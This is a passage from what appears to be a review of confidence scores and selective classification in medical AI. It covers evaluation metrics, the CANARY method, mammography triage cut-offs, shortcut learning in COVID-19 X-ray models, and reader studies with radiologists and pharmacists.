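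The excess AURC is the AURC minus what it would be if the same answers were perfectly ordered. It is 0 for A and higher for B, whose ranking is worse. Accuracy still affects the excess AURC somewhat, because with many cases it equals the average selective-classification gap that Rabanser and Papernot use, and that gap can shrink when only accuracy rises.

The AURC and its excess version also give very confident errors a lot of weight. In a set of ten answers ranked by confidence, moving an error from second place to first, past a right answer, adds 0.1 to the AURC, while moving one from tenth to ninth in the same way adds only 0.011. This is why D has a better AURC than C, although they are equally accurate and D ranks its errors worse.

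*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a later paper from the same research group, proposes the AUGRC to correct this. At each level of coverage, it divides the number of accepted errors by all the cases instead of only the accepted ones. Every swap of neighbouring right and wrong answers then has the same effect, 0.01 in a set of ten, and C correctly comes out ahead of D. (The table uses the formula given earlier for the AUGRC. Averaging the ten levels directly gives slightly higher values, but the difference disappears in large test sets.)

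The paper gives a real example from CIFAR-10 in which one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because of a few very confident errors among 446. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. This problem could be serious for medical datasets whose labels come from written reports, since a score could rank lower in a benchmark because the model was right and the label was wrong.

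The AUGRC still doesn't distinguish A from B. It also gives equal weight to all levels of coverage, including those a hospital would never use. If a hospital accepted only the three most confident of the ten answers, D would make no mistakes and C would make one, so D would be the better choice despite its higher AUGRC. A hospital that knows its cut-off should look at the error rate at that cut-off.

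A score with a higher AUROC for failure detection can still leave more errors at a particular cut-off. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, scored the regions that a model had outlined in street scenes. One score had a slightly higher AUROC than another, 0.842 against 0.838, but left more errors among the 90% of regions it kept, 24.7% against 24.5%. The AUROC pooled all regions, while the error percentage was averaged over images, so the different weighting may explain part of the disagreement.

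*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* applied the AUGRC to the benchmark, and the three best scores changed on five of the six collections. There was still no score that consistently beat softmax, although averaging over dropout runs helped in most settings.

A choice based on familiar data can easily go wrong, as the results on tissue images for detecting cancer show. The table gives the AUGRC as errors accepted per 1,000 cases, averaged over all levels of coverage. The abstention score comes from a network trained with the option of not answering.

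| Score | Hospitals in the training data | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.1 | 91 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 5.6 | 95 |
| ConfidNet | 4.4 | 86 |
| Abstention score | 3.5 | 124 |

The abstention score was the best of the four at the familiar hospitals and the worst at the new one. Part of the change may come from the classifier's accuracy, because the abstention method also alters the classifier's training. ConfidNet did better than softmax in both columns, but on photographs of wild animals it let through 82 errors per 1,000, compared with 48 for softmax. The table omits entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, because the table's task has only two categories, so entropy puts the cases in the same order as softmax and gave exactly the same results.

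### What distances add to softmax

Distances between images seem to provide information that softmax confidence lacks. In one transformer that Shin and Kim studied, the next-to-last layer represents each image as 768 numbers, which softmax confidence reduces to one. Very different images can therefore have the same confidence.

Most distance scores nevertheless give the same information as softmax confidence. Shin and Kim attribute this to cross-entropy training, which pushes the categories apart along the directions that the last layer uses to choose an answer. Distances between images mostly reflect positions along those same directions, so an image near the border between two categories has both low confidence and a poor distance score.

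They tested this by comparing two distances, one to training images of the predicted category and one to training images of any category. Used alone, the distance to the predicted category had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher. After they combined each distance with softmax, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the softmax score already provided nearly all the benefit of using the predicted category.

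The part that does add information lies in the directions that matter least for separating the categories. An image may have the usual signs of its predicted category but be odd in other ways. CANARY, the method that Shin and Kim built on this finding, works in four steps:

1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. In the transformer with 768 features, 256 directions remain.
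2. In these remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted category.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into ranks between 0 and 1, by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. A high rank means a typical image or a confident answer.
4. It combines the two ranks, using a weight w chosen on ordinary validation images:

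score = w × ln(confidence rank) + (1 − w) × ln(distance rank)

If w is 0.8, an image with a confidence rank of 0.6 and a distance rank of 0.05 scores 0.8 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.05 = −1.01. Another image, with ranks of 0.4 and 0.5, scores −0.87. The second image ranks higher, although the network was less confident about it, because the first is very unusual for its predicted category.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks trained on ImageNet, each under 77 shifted conditions, for 385 tests in all. CANARY did at least as well as softmax on excess AURC in 382 tests and on AUROC in 379. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of softmax. The next table gives average AUROCs for failure detection on three of the networks.

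| Network | Softmax confidence | Nearest-neighbour trust score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.841 |

CANARY's gains are reliable but small. It would let through between 0.2 and 2 fewer errors per 1,000 images on average, as measured by the AUGRC. It helped most where softmax ranked errors worst, as with EfficientNet-B4. The same was true of two versions of one transformer that differed only in the last stage of training. The average gain was 0.08 percentage points for the version whose errors softmax ranked better and 0.42 for the other.

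The count of 382 out of 385 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because 75 of the 77 conditions for each network use damaged copies of the same ImageNet validation photographs and so are not independent tests. The weight on softmax was also between 0.70 and 0.95, which made a large loss unlikely.

The nearest-neighbour trust score was at least as good as softmax in 130 conditions by excess AURC but in only 17 by AUROC. Excess AURC gives more weight to very confident errors, so the trust score probably had fewer errors among its highest scores than softmax did, but ranked the rest worse. On one set of especially difficult photographs, the trust score's AUROC with a ResNet-50 network was 0.42, which is below chance, and softmax reached only 0.55.

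Shin and Kim did not test medical images. They point out that CANARY can't detect an error when the image is entirely typical of the wrong category, a weakness it shares with the nearest-neighbour trust score.

### Medical and other tests from 2026

Tests from autumn 2026 support the 2022 conclusion, including on chest X-rays from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Chapagai and colleagues tested their two networks at two hospitals in Hanoi and the two American ones, where each network made more than 300,000 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, so a good warning score would have been useful.

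They compared the distance from the threshold, which serves as softmax confidence here, with two alternatives: agreement between the outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image, and the share of the network's evidence that lay in the chest area, adjusted for the size of that area. Distance from the threshold was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, mirror agreement did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.616 against 0.607 for distance from the threshold.

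The location of the evidence was almost no help in finding errors at the American hospitals, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.54. In Hanoi it reached 0.62 for one network, but distance from the threshold reached 0.69. Chapagai and colleagues also fitted a combined score at the training hospital and applied it elsewhere. Including location made that network's combined score worse in Hanoi, because the relation between location and correctness had reversed. This is a reason for caution about scores like that of Parra and colleagues, which treat well-placed evidence as a reason for trust. However, Chapagai and colleagues measured evidence in the whole chest rather than in the lesions.

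Confidence was the best score available, but it was still not a good one. Its AUROCs for reported findings were between 0.61 and 0.69, lower than those in the 2022 medical benchmark. Keeping only the more confident half of one network's findings in Hanoi lowered the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, which was still high enough that a radiologist would have had to check every finding.

Another score measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the image is changed slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested it on everyday and medical images with six mild changes, such as a small rotation or some blur. On undamaged images, the score was worse than softmax at finding errors in every family of models. For one family of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower on average, and it took 8 to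 15 times as much computing.

They also proved a result that helps explain why. An answer can change only if

margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw outputs

where the margin is the gap between the two highest raw outputs. Suppose an X-ray has raw outputs of 3 for "no pneumonia" and 1 for "pneumonia", a margin of 2. After a small rotation they become 2.2 and 2.4, so the answer flips. The outputs have moved by −0.8 and 1.4, a change of size 1.61, and √2 × 1.61 is 2.28, which is more than the margin. If the margin had been 4, no change of that size could have flipped the answer.

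A flip therefore depends on the margin, which softmax already reflects, and on how far the outputs move. Kalita and Singh found that, among undamaged images with similar margins, the size of the movement was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.515. Consistency added information on noisy photographs, but the gain did not carry over to types of change missing from the data used to fit the combined score. Consistency was also much better than softmax at recognising images deliberately altered to fool the network. For fairly weak attacks, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax.

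*ShiftGuard* is a smaller test, with one network, one training run and uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. Softmax detected failures with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance from the centre of the predicted category and 0.881 for a combination of softmax, entropy and distance. Shin and Kim's findings suggest that such a distance should add nothing to softmax, because it includes the directions that softmax already reflects. But the combination did worse than softmax alone, which suggests that the way scores are combined also matters. *ShiftGuard* fitted its combination to predict the chance of error, using 1,000 images with only 76 errors, while CANARY chose its single weight to give the best ranking.

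The difference in ranking affected how many answers the model could give under a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* used 1,000 labelled images to find cut-offs at which the true error rate was very likely below 5%. The model could then answer 85% of the test images with entropy and 81% with the three-part combination. With only 250 labelled images, no cut-off for the combination met the requirement.

Such guarantees need many labelled cases. A hospital that chose one cut-off in advance and wanted 95% certainty that the error rate was below 5% would need at least 59 accepted cases with no errors, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. *ShiftGuard* compared 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, so it had to allow for the chance that one would look good by luck, which raises the minimum to 171 by the same calculation.

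## Retrospective tests on patient data

Benchmarks usually summarise a trust score's performance over many cut-offs, but a hospital has to choose one. Researchers can use stored patient records to find a cut-off that meets a safety target, then count the sick patients whose images no doctor would have read. Records from ordinary screening contain a disease at its real frequency, and records from other hospitals show whether the same cut-off still works there. Many records also include the doctors' original decisions, so researchers can see how well doctors did on the cases the score would have sent to them.

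### Turning a safety target into cut-offs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, let clinicians choose two targets: the lowest acceptable precision for positive answers and the lowest acceptable negative predictive value for negative ones. Their method, SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic), searches a set of stored cases for cut-offs that meet the targets and sorts patients into three zones:

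- The rule-out zone covers the lowest outputs, up to the highest cut-off at which the cases below it still meet the target for negative answers. These patients need no reading by a doctor.
- The rule-in zone covers the highest outputs, down to the lowest cut-off at which the cases above it still meet the target for positive answers. These patients go straight to further tests.
- The grey zone lies between the two, and a doctor reads every case in it.

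Each target applies to a zone as a whole. Suppose that none of the 190 patients with the lowest outputs has cancer, but two of the next ten do. The negative predictive value for all 200 is 198 / 200 = 99%, so all 200 could skip the doctor under a 99% target, even though the cancer rate among the last ten is 20%.

To compare products, Kim and colleagues calculate a "grey zone area" by multiplying the share of healthy patients outside the rule-out zone by the share of sick patients outside the rule-in zone. Shares of 60% and 50%, for example, give an area of 0.30. Two simulated models with the same AUROC, 0.960, had areas of 0.71 and 0.34 at a target of 100%, so a hospital could not have told from the AUROC how much work each would leave for its doctors.

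### Two mammography products

Kim and colleagues then compared two FDA-cleared products for detecting breast cancer, using 1,000 screening mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, 400 of them from women with cancer. Product 1 had the higher AUROC (0.928 against 0.882), and its grey zone shrank faster when they relaxed the targets below 95%. With the targets at 100%, however, product 2 ruled out cancer in 290 women, compared with 167 for product 1.

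At this setting, neither product ruled out a woman with cancer, but they differed in how many mammograms radiologists would still have to read. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe product 1 as operationally less safe for high-confidence screening.

The reversal is possible because the AUROC uses every pair of sick and healthy patients, while the 100% cut-off depends only on the woman with cancer who has the lowest output. A product that gave 399 of the 400 cancers a higher output than any healthy woman, and the last cancer the lowest output of all, would have an AUROC of 399/400, or almost 1, but could not rule out anyone at the 100% cut-off.

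This also makes the comparison fragile, since one unusual or mislabelled cancer could completely change either product's result. Kim and colleagues report a 95% interval of 87 to 150 for the difference of 123 women. They calculated it by resampling the same 1,000 cases, and resampling can't produce a cancer with a lower output than those in the data. They acknowledge that the cut-offs may be unstable for this reason and call for larger studies at several hospitals.

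They also do not describe a separate set of patients for testing the cut-offs. If a cut-off sits at the lowest output among 400 cancers, a new cancer from the same population has a 1 in 401 chance of falling below it. Among another 1,000 such women, each product would therefore rule out about one woman with cancer on average, despite the target of 100%.

The original radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, mainly because they raised false alarms there. This suggests that a product could prevent some false alarms if the cut-off held up on new patients. It doesn't show that the products judged these women better than the radiologists did, because Kim and colleagues defined the zone to contain no errors by the product.

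### Realistic prevalence

Far fewer than 40% of women in ordinary screening have cancer. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 examinations from the Dutch national screening programme, which included 366 cancers, or about 9 per 1,000.

At that rate, a product that classified every woman as healthy would have a negative predictive value of 99.1%. A 99% target would give no protection, because SA-ROC would place every woman in the rule-out zone. A screening programme could instead limit the share of cancers that fall in that zone. This share doesn't change just because cancer is rarer.

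### Mammograms that only the AI reads

Verboom and colleagues simulated a programme in which the AI decides alone when its uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read the rest. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. They chose the cut-offs using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

The AI's predictions were classed as certain for 38% of the examinations, so radiologists would have had 38% less to read. Recalls, in which a woman returns for further tests, hardly changed, at 23.6 per 1,000 examinations compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.7 with double reading. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations with certain predictions and 0.87 on the others.

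The simulated programme missed one cancer that the real one had found, an early cancer visible as small calcium deposits in a 52-year-old woman. One of the two radiologists had also judged her mammogram normal, but the other had not, and she was recalled after further review. One loss among the roughly 166 screen-detected cancers in the test half is compatible with a true loss of about 3%. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions alone, and Verboom, quoted by RSNA, says most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

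In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used validation data to set two cut-offs. In their main version, they chose the lower cut-off to keep 97% of cancers above it and the upper one to keep 98% of healthy women below it. The AI labelled examinations below the lower cut-off normal and flagged those above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decided the rest.

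The table shows results from two German screening sites that supplied no training data. Leibig and colleagues weighted the cases to match the real screening population.

| Who decides | Cancers kept above lower cut-off (target) | Healthy women kept below upper cut-off (target) | Examinations triaged as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | – | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
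| AI alone | – | – | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI and radiologist | 95% | 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| AI and radiologist, main version | 97% | 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| AI and radiologist | 99% | 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

When the AI decided every case, it did worse than the radiologist, but the main combination of the two did better than either alone. This is good evidence that a model's confidence can be useful even when the model is less accurate than a doctor. The higher sensitivity must come from the upper cut-off, because labelling more examinations normal cannot find extra cancers. A hospital that bought only the triage function should not expect to find more cancers.

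The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every confident answer from the AI, including wrong ones. The AI also replaces only part of one radiologist's work. In the German programme a second radiologist reads each mammogram independently and could still detect a cancer in one that the AI wrongly labelled normal. The AI's developer, Vara, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

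Two other studies examined the effect of moving the cut-off to save more work, both with AI systems that score examinations from 1 to 10. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* covers 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal would have halved the reading and lowered the rate of screen-detected cancers from 0.61% to 0.60%. Treating scores of 1 to 9 as normal would have lowered the rate to 0.53%, or about 80 fewer cancers found per 100,000 examinations.

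In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a cut-off at 5 also reduced reading by about half (47%), but it excluded 7% of cancers. A cut-off at 2 reduced reading by 17% and excluded only 1% of cancers. The 2,652 examinations came from earlier studies of radiologists' performance, and a quarter of them showed cancer, so the difference from the Norwegian result may reflect the cases as well as the software. This is a reason to set the cut-off using patients like those the hospital will screen.

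### Overlap between the AI's errors and the doctor's

The number of cancers a programme loses also depends on whether the AI and the radiologist miss the same ones. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of 100 cancers and the AI rules out five of the 100. The programme still finds 90 if the radiologist would have missed those five anyway, but only 85 if the radiologist would have found them all.

For healthy women, by contrast, it is better if the AI and the radiologist disagree, because the AI removes a radiologist's false alarm only if it rules out a woman the radiologist found suspicious. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves for several common statistical models that, when AI rules patients out, the combined performance improves as the two sets of scores agree more on sick patients and less on healthy ones. The paper's models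 also fitted the results from three collections of mammograms.

A benchmark without doctors' readings can't measure this overlap. The overlap matters most in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Mastrianni and colleagues note that if AI ruled out a woman's mammogram there, a human might never read it.

### Confident for the wrong reason

A network can learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of disease. Developers trained many early COVID-19 models on X-rays that came from one source for patients with COVID-19 and from another for other patients, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the source.

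DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a collection with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 other images from a single American hospital. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on images from Spain.

To find out what the networks had learned, DeGrave and colleagues took the small markers that show the left or right side of the body and swapped them between X-rays. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Such a network can assign high confidence to an answer because of a letter in the corner of the image. A nearest-neighbour score might not reveal the problem, since the closest training images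 could have the same kind of marker.

A model could also use age as a shortcut. The systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) found that 16 of 61 papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from young children. A model that separates these from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 may only be telling children from adults.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for less visible shortcuts. They changed the sharpness of half of a set of normal chest X-rays and trained a network to tell the two halves apart, so it had no signs of disease to learn from. They did the same with contrast, using a second network. If either network could then separate COVID-19 images from the others in a new collection, the two groups had to differ in image quality.

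Both the TRUDLMIA papers and He et al. reported gains in trust scores on the COVIDx collection. In that collection, the sharpness network separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. In three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two COVID-19 classifiers, one on COVIDx and the other on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The Henry Ford X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months.

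| Training data | AUROC on test images from the same collection | AUROC on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A hospital that compared the two classifiers on their own test images would have chosen the one that barely works on other data. The table shows that near-perfect results on COVIDx, and high confidence in right answers there, are weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the disease. It doesn't show how the published networks would have done, because Zhang and colleagues trained their own and used a later version of COVIDx than the 2021 trust experiment did.

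Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will look accurate at both. A stricter test deliberately breaks the link. In one experiment in *MIMM-X* (2025), a network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from data in which the diagnosis was correlated with sex, age and a third factor. Its accuracy was 85.4% on similar data and 57.4% when the correlations were reversed. A training method designed to remove the shortcuts gave 81.7% and 70.2%, so a developer who tested only on similar data would have rejected the safer model.

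### Another hospital or scanner

Cut-offs can fail even without a shortcut, because images vary between machines. Breast images are processed before anyone sees them, and AI software may work less well with settings that were not in its training data. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) therefore used routine test images to survey how these settings differ between machines in the United Kingdom.

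Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial product on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three types of machine. They found that its performance differed considerably between machine types, and they compared a common cut-off with a separate one for each type. Setting separate cut-offs requires enough cancers from each machine type, but the study had 130 in all, or about 43 per type if they were evenly spread. With 43 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

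Leibig and colleagues found more stable results. Their combined approach had consistent sensitivity across eight sites and three manufacturers. But the training data included images from all three manufacturers, and the tests didn't include machines from any others, so a hospital that uses another manufacturer's machine can't rely on this result.

A cut-off for ruling patients out is especially sensitive to such changes. If a new scanner lowers all the outputs slightly, more cancers fall below the cut-off, and nobody reads those images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored examinations from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). When the researchers later ran the system on current cases at 12 sites, without affecting care, its outputs had shifted enough that they had to reset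 the cut-offs.

### What counts as a miss

An error rate also depends on how researchers decide who was really sick. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 43.7% in the NHS study, while a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% in the German study. Much of this gap probably comes from which cancers the researchers counted. The NHS researchers followed women for 39 months, so they could include cancers not found at screening. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers detected at screening.

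The German definition suits a comparison between one reader and the full programme, but it can make confident negative answers look safer than they are. If the AI and both radiologists call a mammogram normal and the woman develops a cancer a year later, she is not in the data. Long follow-up can make these answers look less safe than they are, because some of the cancers that appear within 39 months may have been invisible on the original image, and no score could have detected them.

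COVID-19 studies involve a similar choice of reference. A patient can have a positive laboratory test and a normal chest X-ray. If the laboratory test is the reference, a confident "no COVID-19" from a model that reads only the X-ray counts as a confident error, although a radiologist might have given the same answer. To check whether this could explain their networks' poor results in Spain, DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had found suspicious. Performance still dropped, which supports their explanation that the networks had learned shortcuts.

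### Groups of patients

A group of patients is in more danger when the AI is confidently wrong about them than when it is uncertain. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Radiologists would therefore read more of their mammograms, which saves less work but leaves these women with the usual care. When the AI is confidently wrong, patients lose the protection of a radiologist's reading.

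*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) gives an example involving chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Drains are visible on X-rays, and most patients with one have a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to rely on the drain. On a test set in which collapsed lungs were equally common with and without drains, a classifier was overconfident for one group and underconfident for the other.

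The overall calibration error may not show this. If a bin contains equal numbers from both groups, and confidence is 10 percentage points too high in one and 10 points too low in the other, the average gap is zero. The proposed remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as if the disease were equally common in both. In tests on collapsed lungs, this did much better than the other methods, but it requires knowing which feature the network used as a shortcut.

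The mammography results are more reassuring. Leibig and colleagues found that AI alone had lower sensitivity than radiologists in several groups, but AI combined with radiologists had no significant loss in any. The NHS study found no systematic differences between demographic groups. But a non-significant result can still hide a real loss in a small group, and so can an overall error rate. If a score accepts 1,000 answers, with five errors among 950 patients and five among the other 50, the overall error rate is 1%, but the rate in the smaller group is 10%.

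### How many patients a test needs

Several of the chest X-ray experiments tested networks on 200 patients with COVID-19, and two of the networks each missed 10 of them. That is a miss rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. If the true rate were 9%, about 1 in 40 tests of 200 patients would still produce 10 or fewer misses.

Showing that errors are very rare takes more cases than many studies have. A hospital needs 299 accepted cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, by the same calculation that gave 59 error-free cases for a limit of 5%. If there is one error, it needs 473 cases. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases with no errors. Product 2 correctly ruled out 290 women, slightly fewer than the 299 needed for the 1% limit. The calculation wouldn't apply to them anyway, because Kim and colleagues chose the cut-off after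 seeing which women had cancer.

Wrong reference diagnoses make the test harder to pass. If 1% of them are wrong, even a score that accepted only correct answers would have about a 5% chance of showing no apparent errors in 299 cases.

In a screening study, the number of cancers matters more than the number of women. To show that fewer than 1% of cancers fall in the rule-out zone, a study needs 299 cancers, with none scoring below a cut-off fixed in advance. At the Dutch rate of about 9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, finding that many requires about 34,000 examinations. Showing the same result separately for women with dense breasts, or for each type of scanner, requires 299 cancers in every group.

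Images from the same patient are often much alike, so several slices of one brain should not be counted as several patients. In *TrustNet*, Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026) tested a stroke detector with uncertainty estimates on 200 slices from brain CT scans. Their whole collection of 2,023 slices came from 94 people. They also set up a test split by patient, with 16 people who had had a stroke and four who had not. Even if a model raised no false alarms among four people, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%.

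## Studies with clinicians and in working clinics

Stored records can show which cases a score would send to a doctor, but not what the doctor does after seeing the score. Few researchers have tested how doctors respond. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies of uncertainty estimates and found that researchers had rarely used them to build clinicians' trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, the certainty figure improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

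### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 patients. They read the X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history, in random order. Five chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

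The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' diagnoses. The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' diagnoses by 4%.

Radiologists did better with the AI's advice than without it when the AI gave a probability below 20% that the condition was present. They did worse with the advice when the probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who weighed the probabilities correctly could not do worse on average by seeing them, so the radiologists must have been combining them wrongly with what they saw for themselves.

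Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula for the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what the radiologist did not already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI's output too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

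Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. An AI detects the same shadow, and its output alone would triple the odds. If the AI has detected nothing else, the right estimate is still 70%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice would reach odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Giving the AI half weight would still raise the estimate to about 80%. Better calibration would not prevent this error, because the AI's probability can be perfectly calibrated and still be based only on what the radiologist has already seen.

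Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's output and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases were best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its output. This supports using the AI's confidence to divide cases between the AI and radiologists, rather than displaying it beside every answer. But the radiologists had seen only 50 practice examples with the AI's output. By the same calculation, radiologists with AI help would be the best choice for many more cases if they learned to combine the AI's output correctly with their own judgement.

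*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a reader study, found a similar result. Radiologists had an AUROC of 0.830 alone and 0.840 with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 0.859. Using the AI's opinion only in uncertain cases gave 0.843, hardly different from using it throughout. A model that combined the radiologists' assessments with the AI's scores reached 0.884, so the two contained different information, and the radiologists had used little of what the AI's scores could add.

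### A randomised trial with pharmacists

The radiology experiment compared showing probabilities with using no AI, so it can't show what a certainty figure adds to AI advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists, who checked whether photographs of filled pill bottles matched the prescribed drug. Half of them, chosen at random, saw only whether the pills matched on imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predicted probabilities, which showed how much the network's predictions varied.

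Each pharmacist made 100 checks with the AI and 100 without it. Lester and colleagues chose cases so that the AI made far more mistakes than usual. The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly. The numbers of decisions in each AI group were calculated from the study's design.

| AI's advice | Decisions per AI group | No AI | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
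| Right to reject a wrong drug | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right to accept a correct drug | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong to accept a wrong drug | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong to reject a correct drug | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong drug. Pharmacists decided correctly in 25 of 30 cases with the histogram and 23 of 30 without it, a difference far too small to support that conclusion.

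The rest of the table shows that pharmacists with the histogram followed wrong advice less often than those without it, about 14% of the time compared with 19%. But they also followed right advice less often, at 95% compared with 97%. Because most of the advice was right, their overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.1% compared with 94.2%. Both groups did better than the 91.3% that pharmacists achieved without AI, although the cases without AI used different images.

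Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but some pharmacy errors are more serious than others. The histogram group caught about 95% of the wrong drugs, compared with about 91% in the other group, but it also rejected about 46 more of the 900 drugs that the AI had rightly accepted. A pharmacy might well accept those extra checks, since a wrong drug can harm a patient. The evidence for the benefit is still limited, because each group had only 15 pharmacists and those in the histogram group were younger on average.

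Experts can also follow wrong advice when they are shown an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses (40%) in which it was wrong. Some of the wrong answers had high uncertainty and others low, so the 40% combines cases in which experts ignored a useful warning with cases in which they may have used the score as intended.

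### Where trust and correct reliance part

In interviews reported in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named the confidence level and a heatmap of suspicious areas as the most essential information, though one cared mainly about the heatmap. Adding such information does not always raise clinicians' trust, however.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of explanations, in which they include confidence figures. Trust rose in five studies, did not change in three, and could rise or fall in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. One of the five positive studies asked 295 physicians about their attitudes, which is weaker evidence than watching them use a system. In another study, explanations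 made 41 practitioners more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

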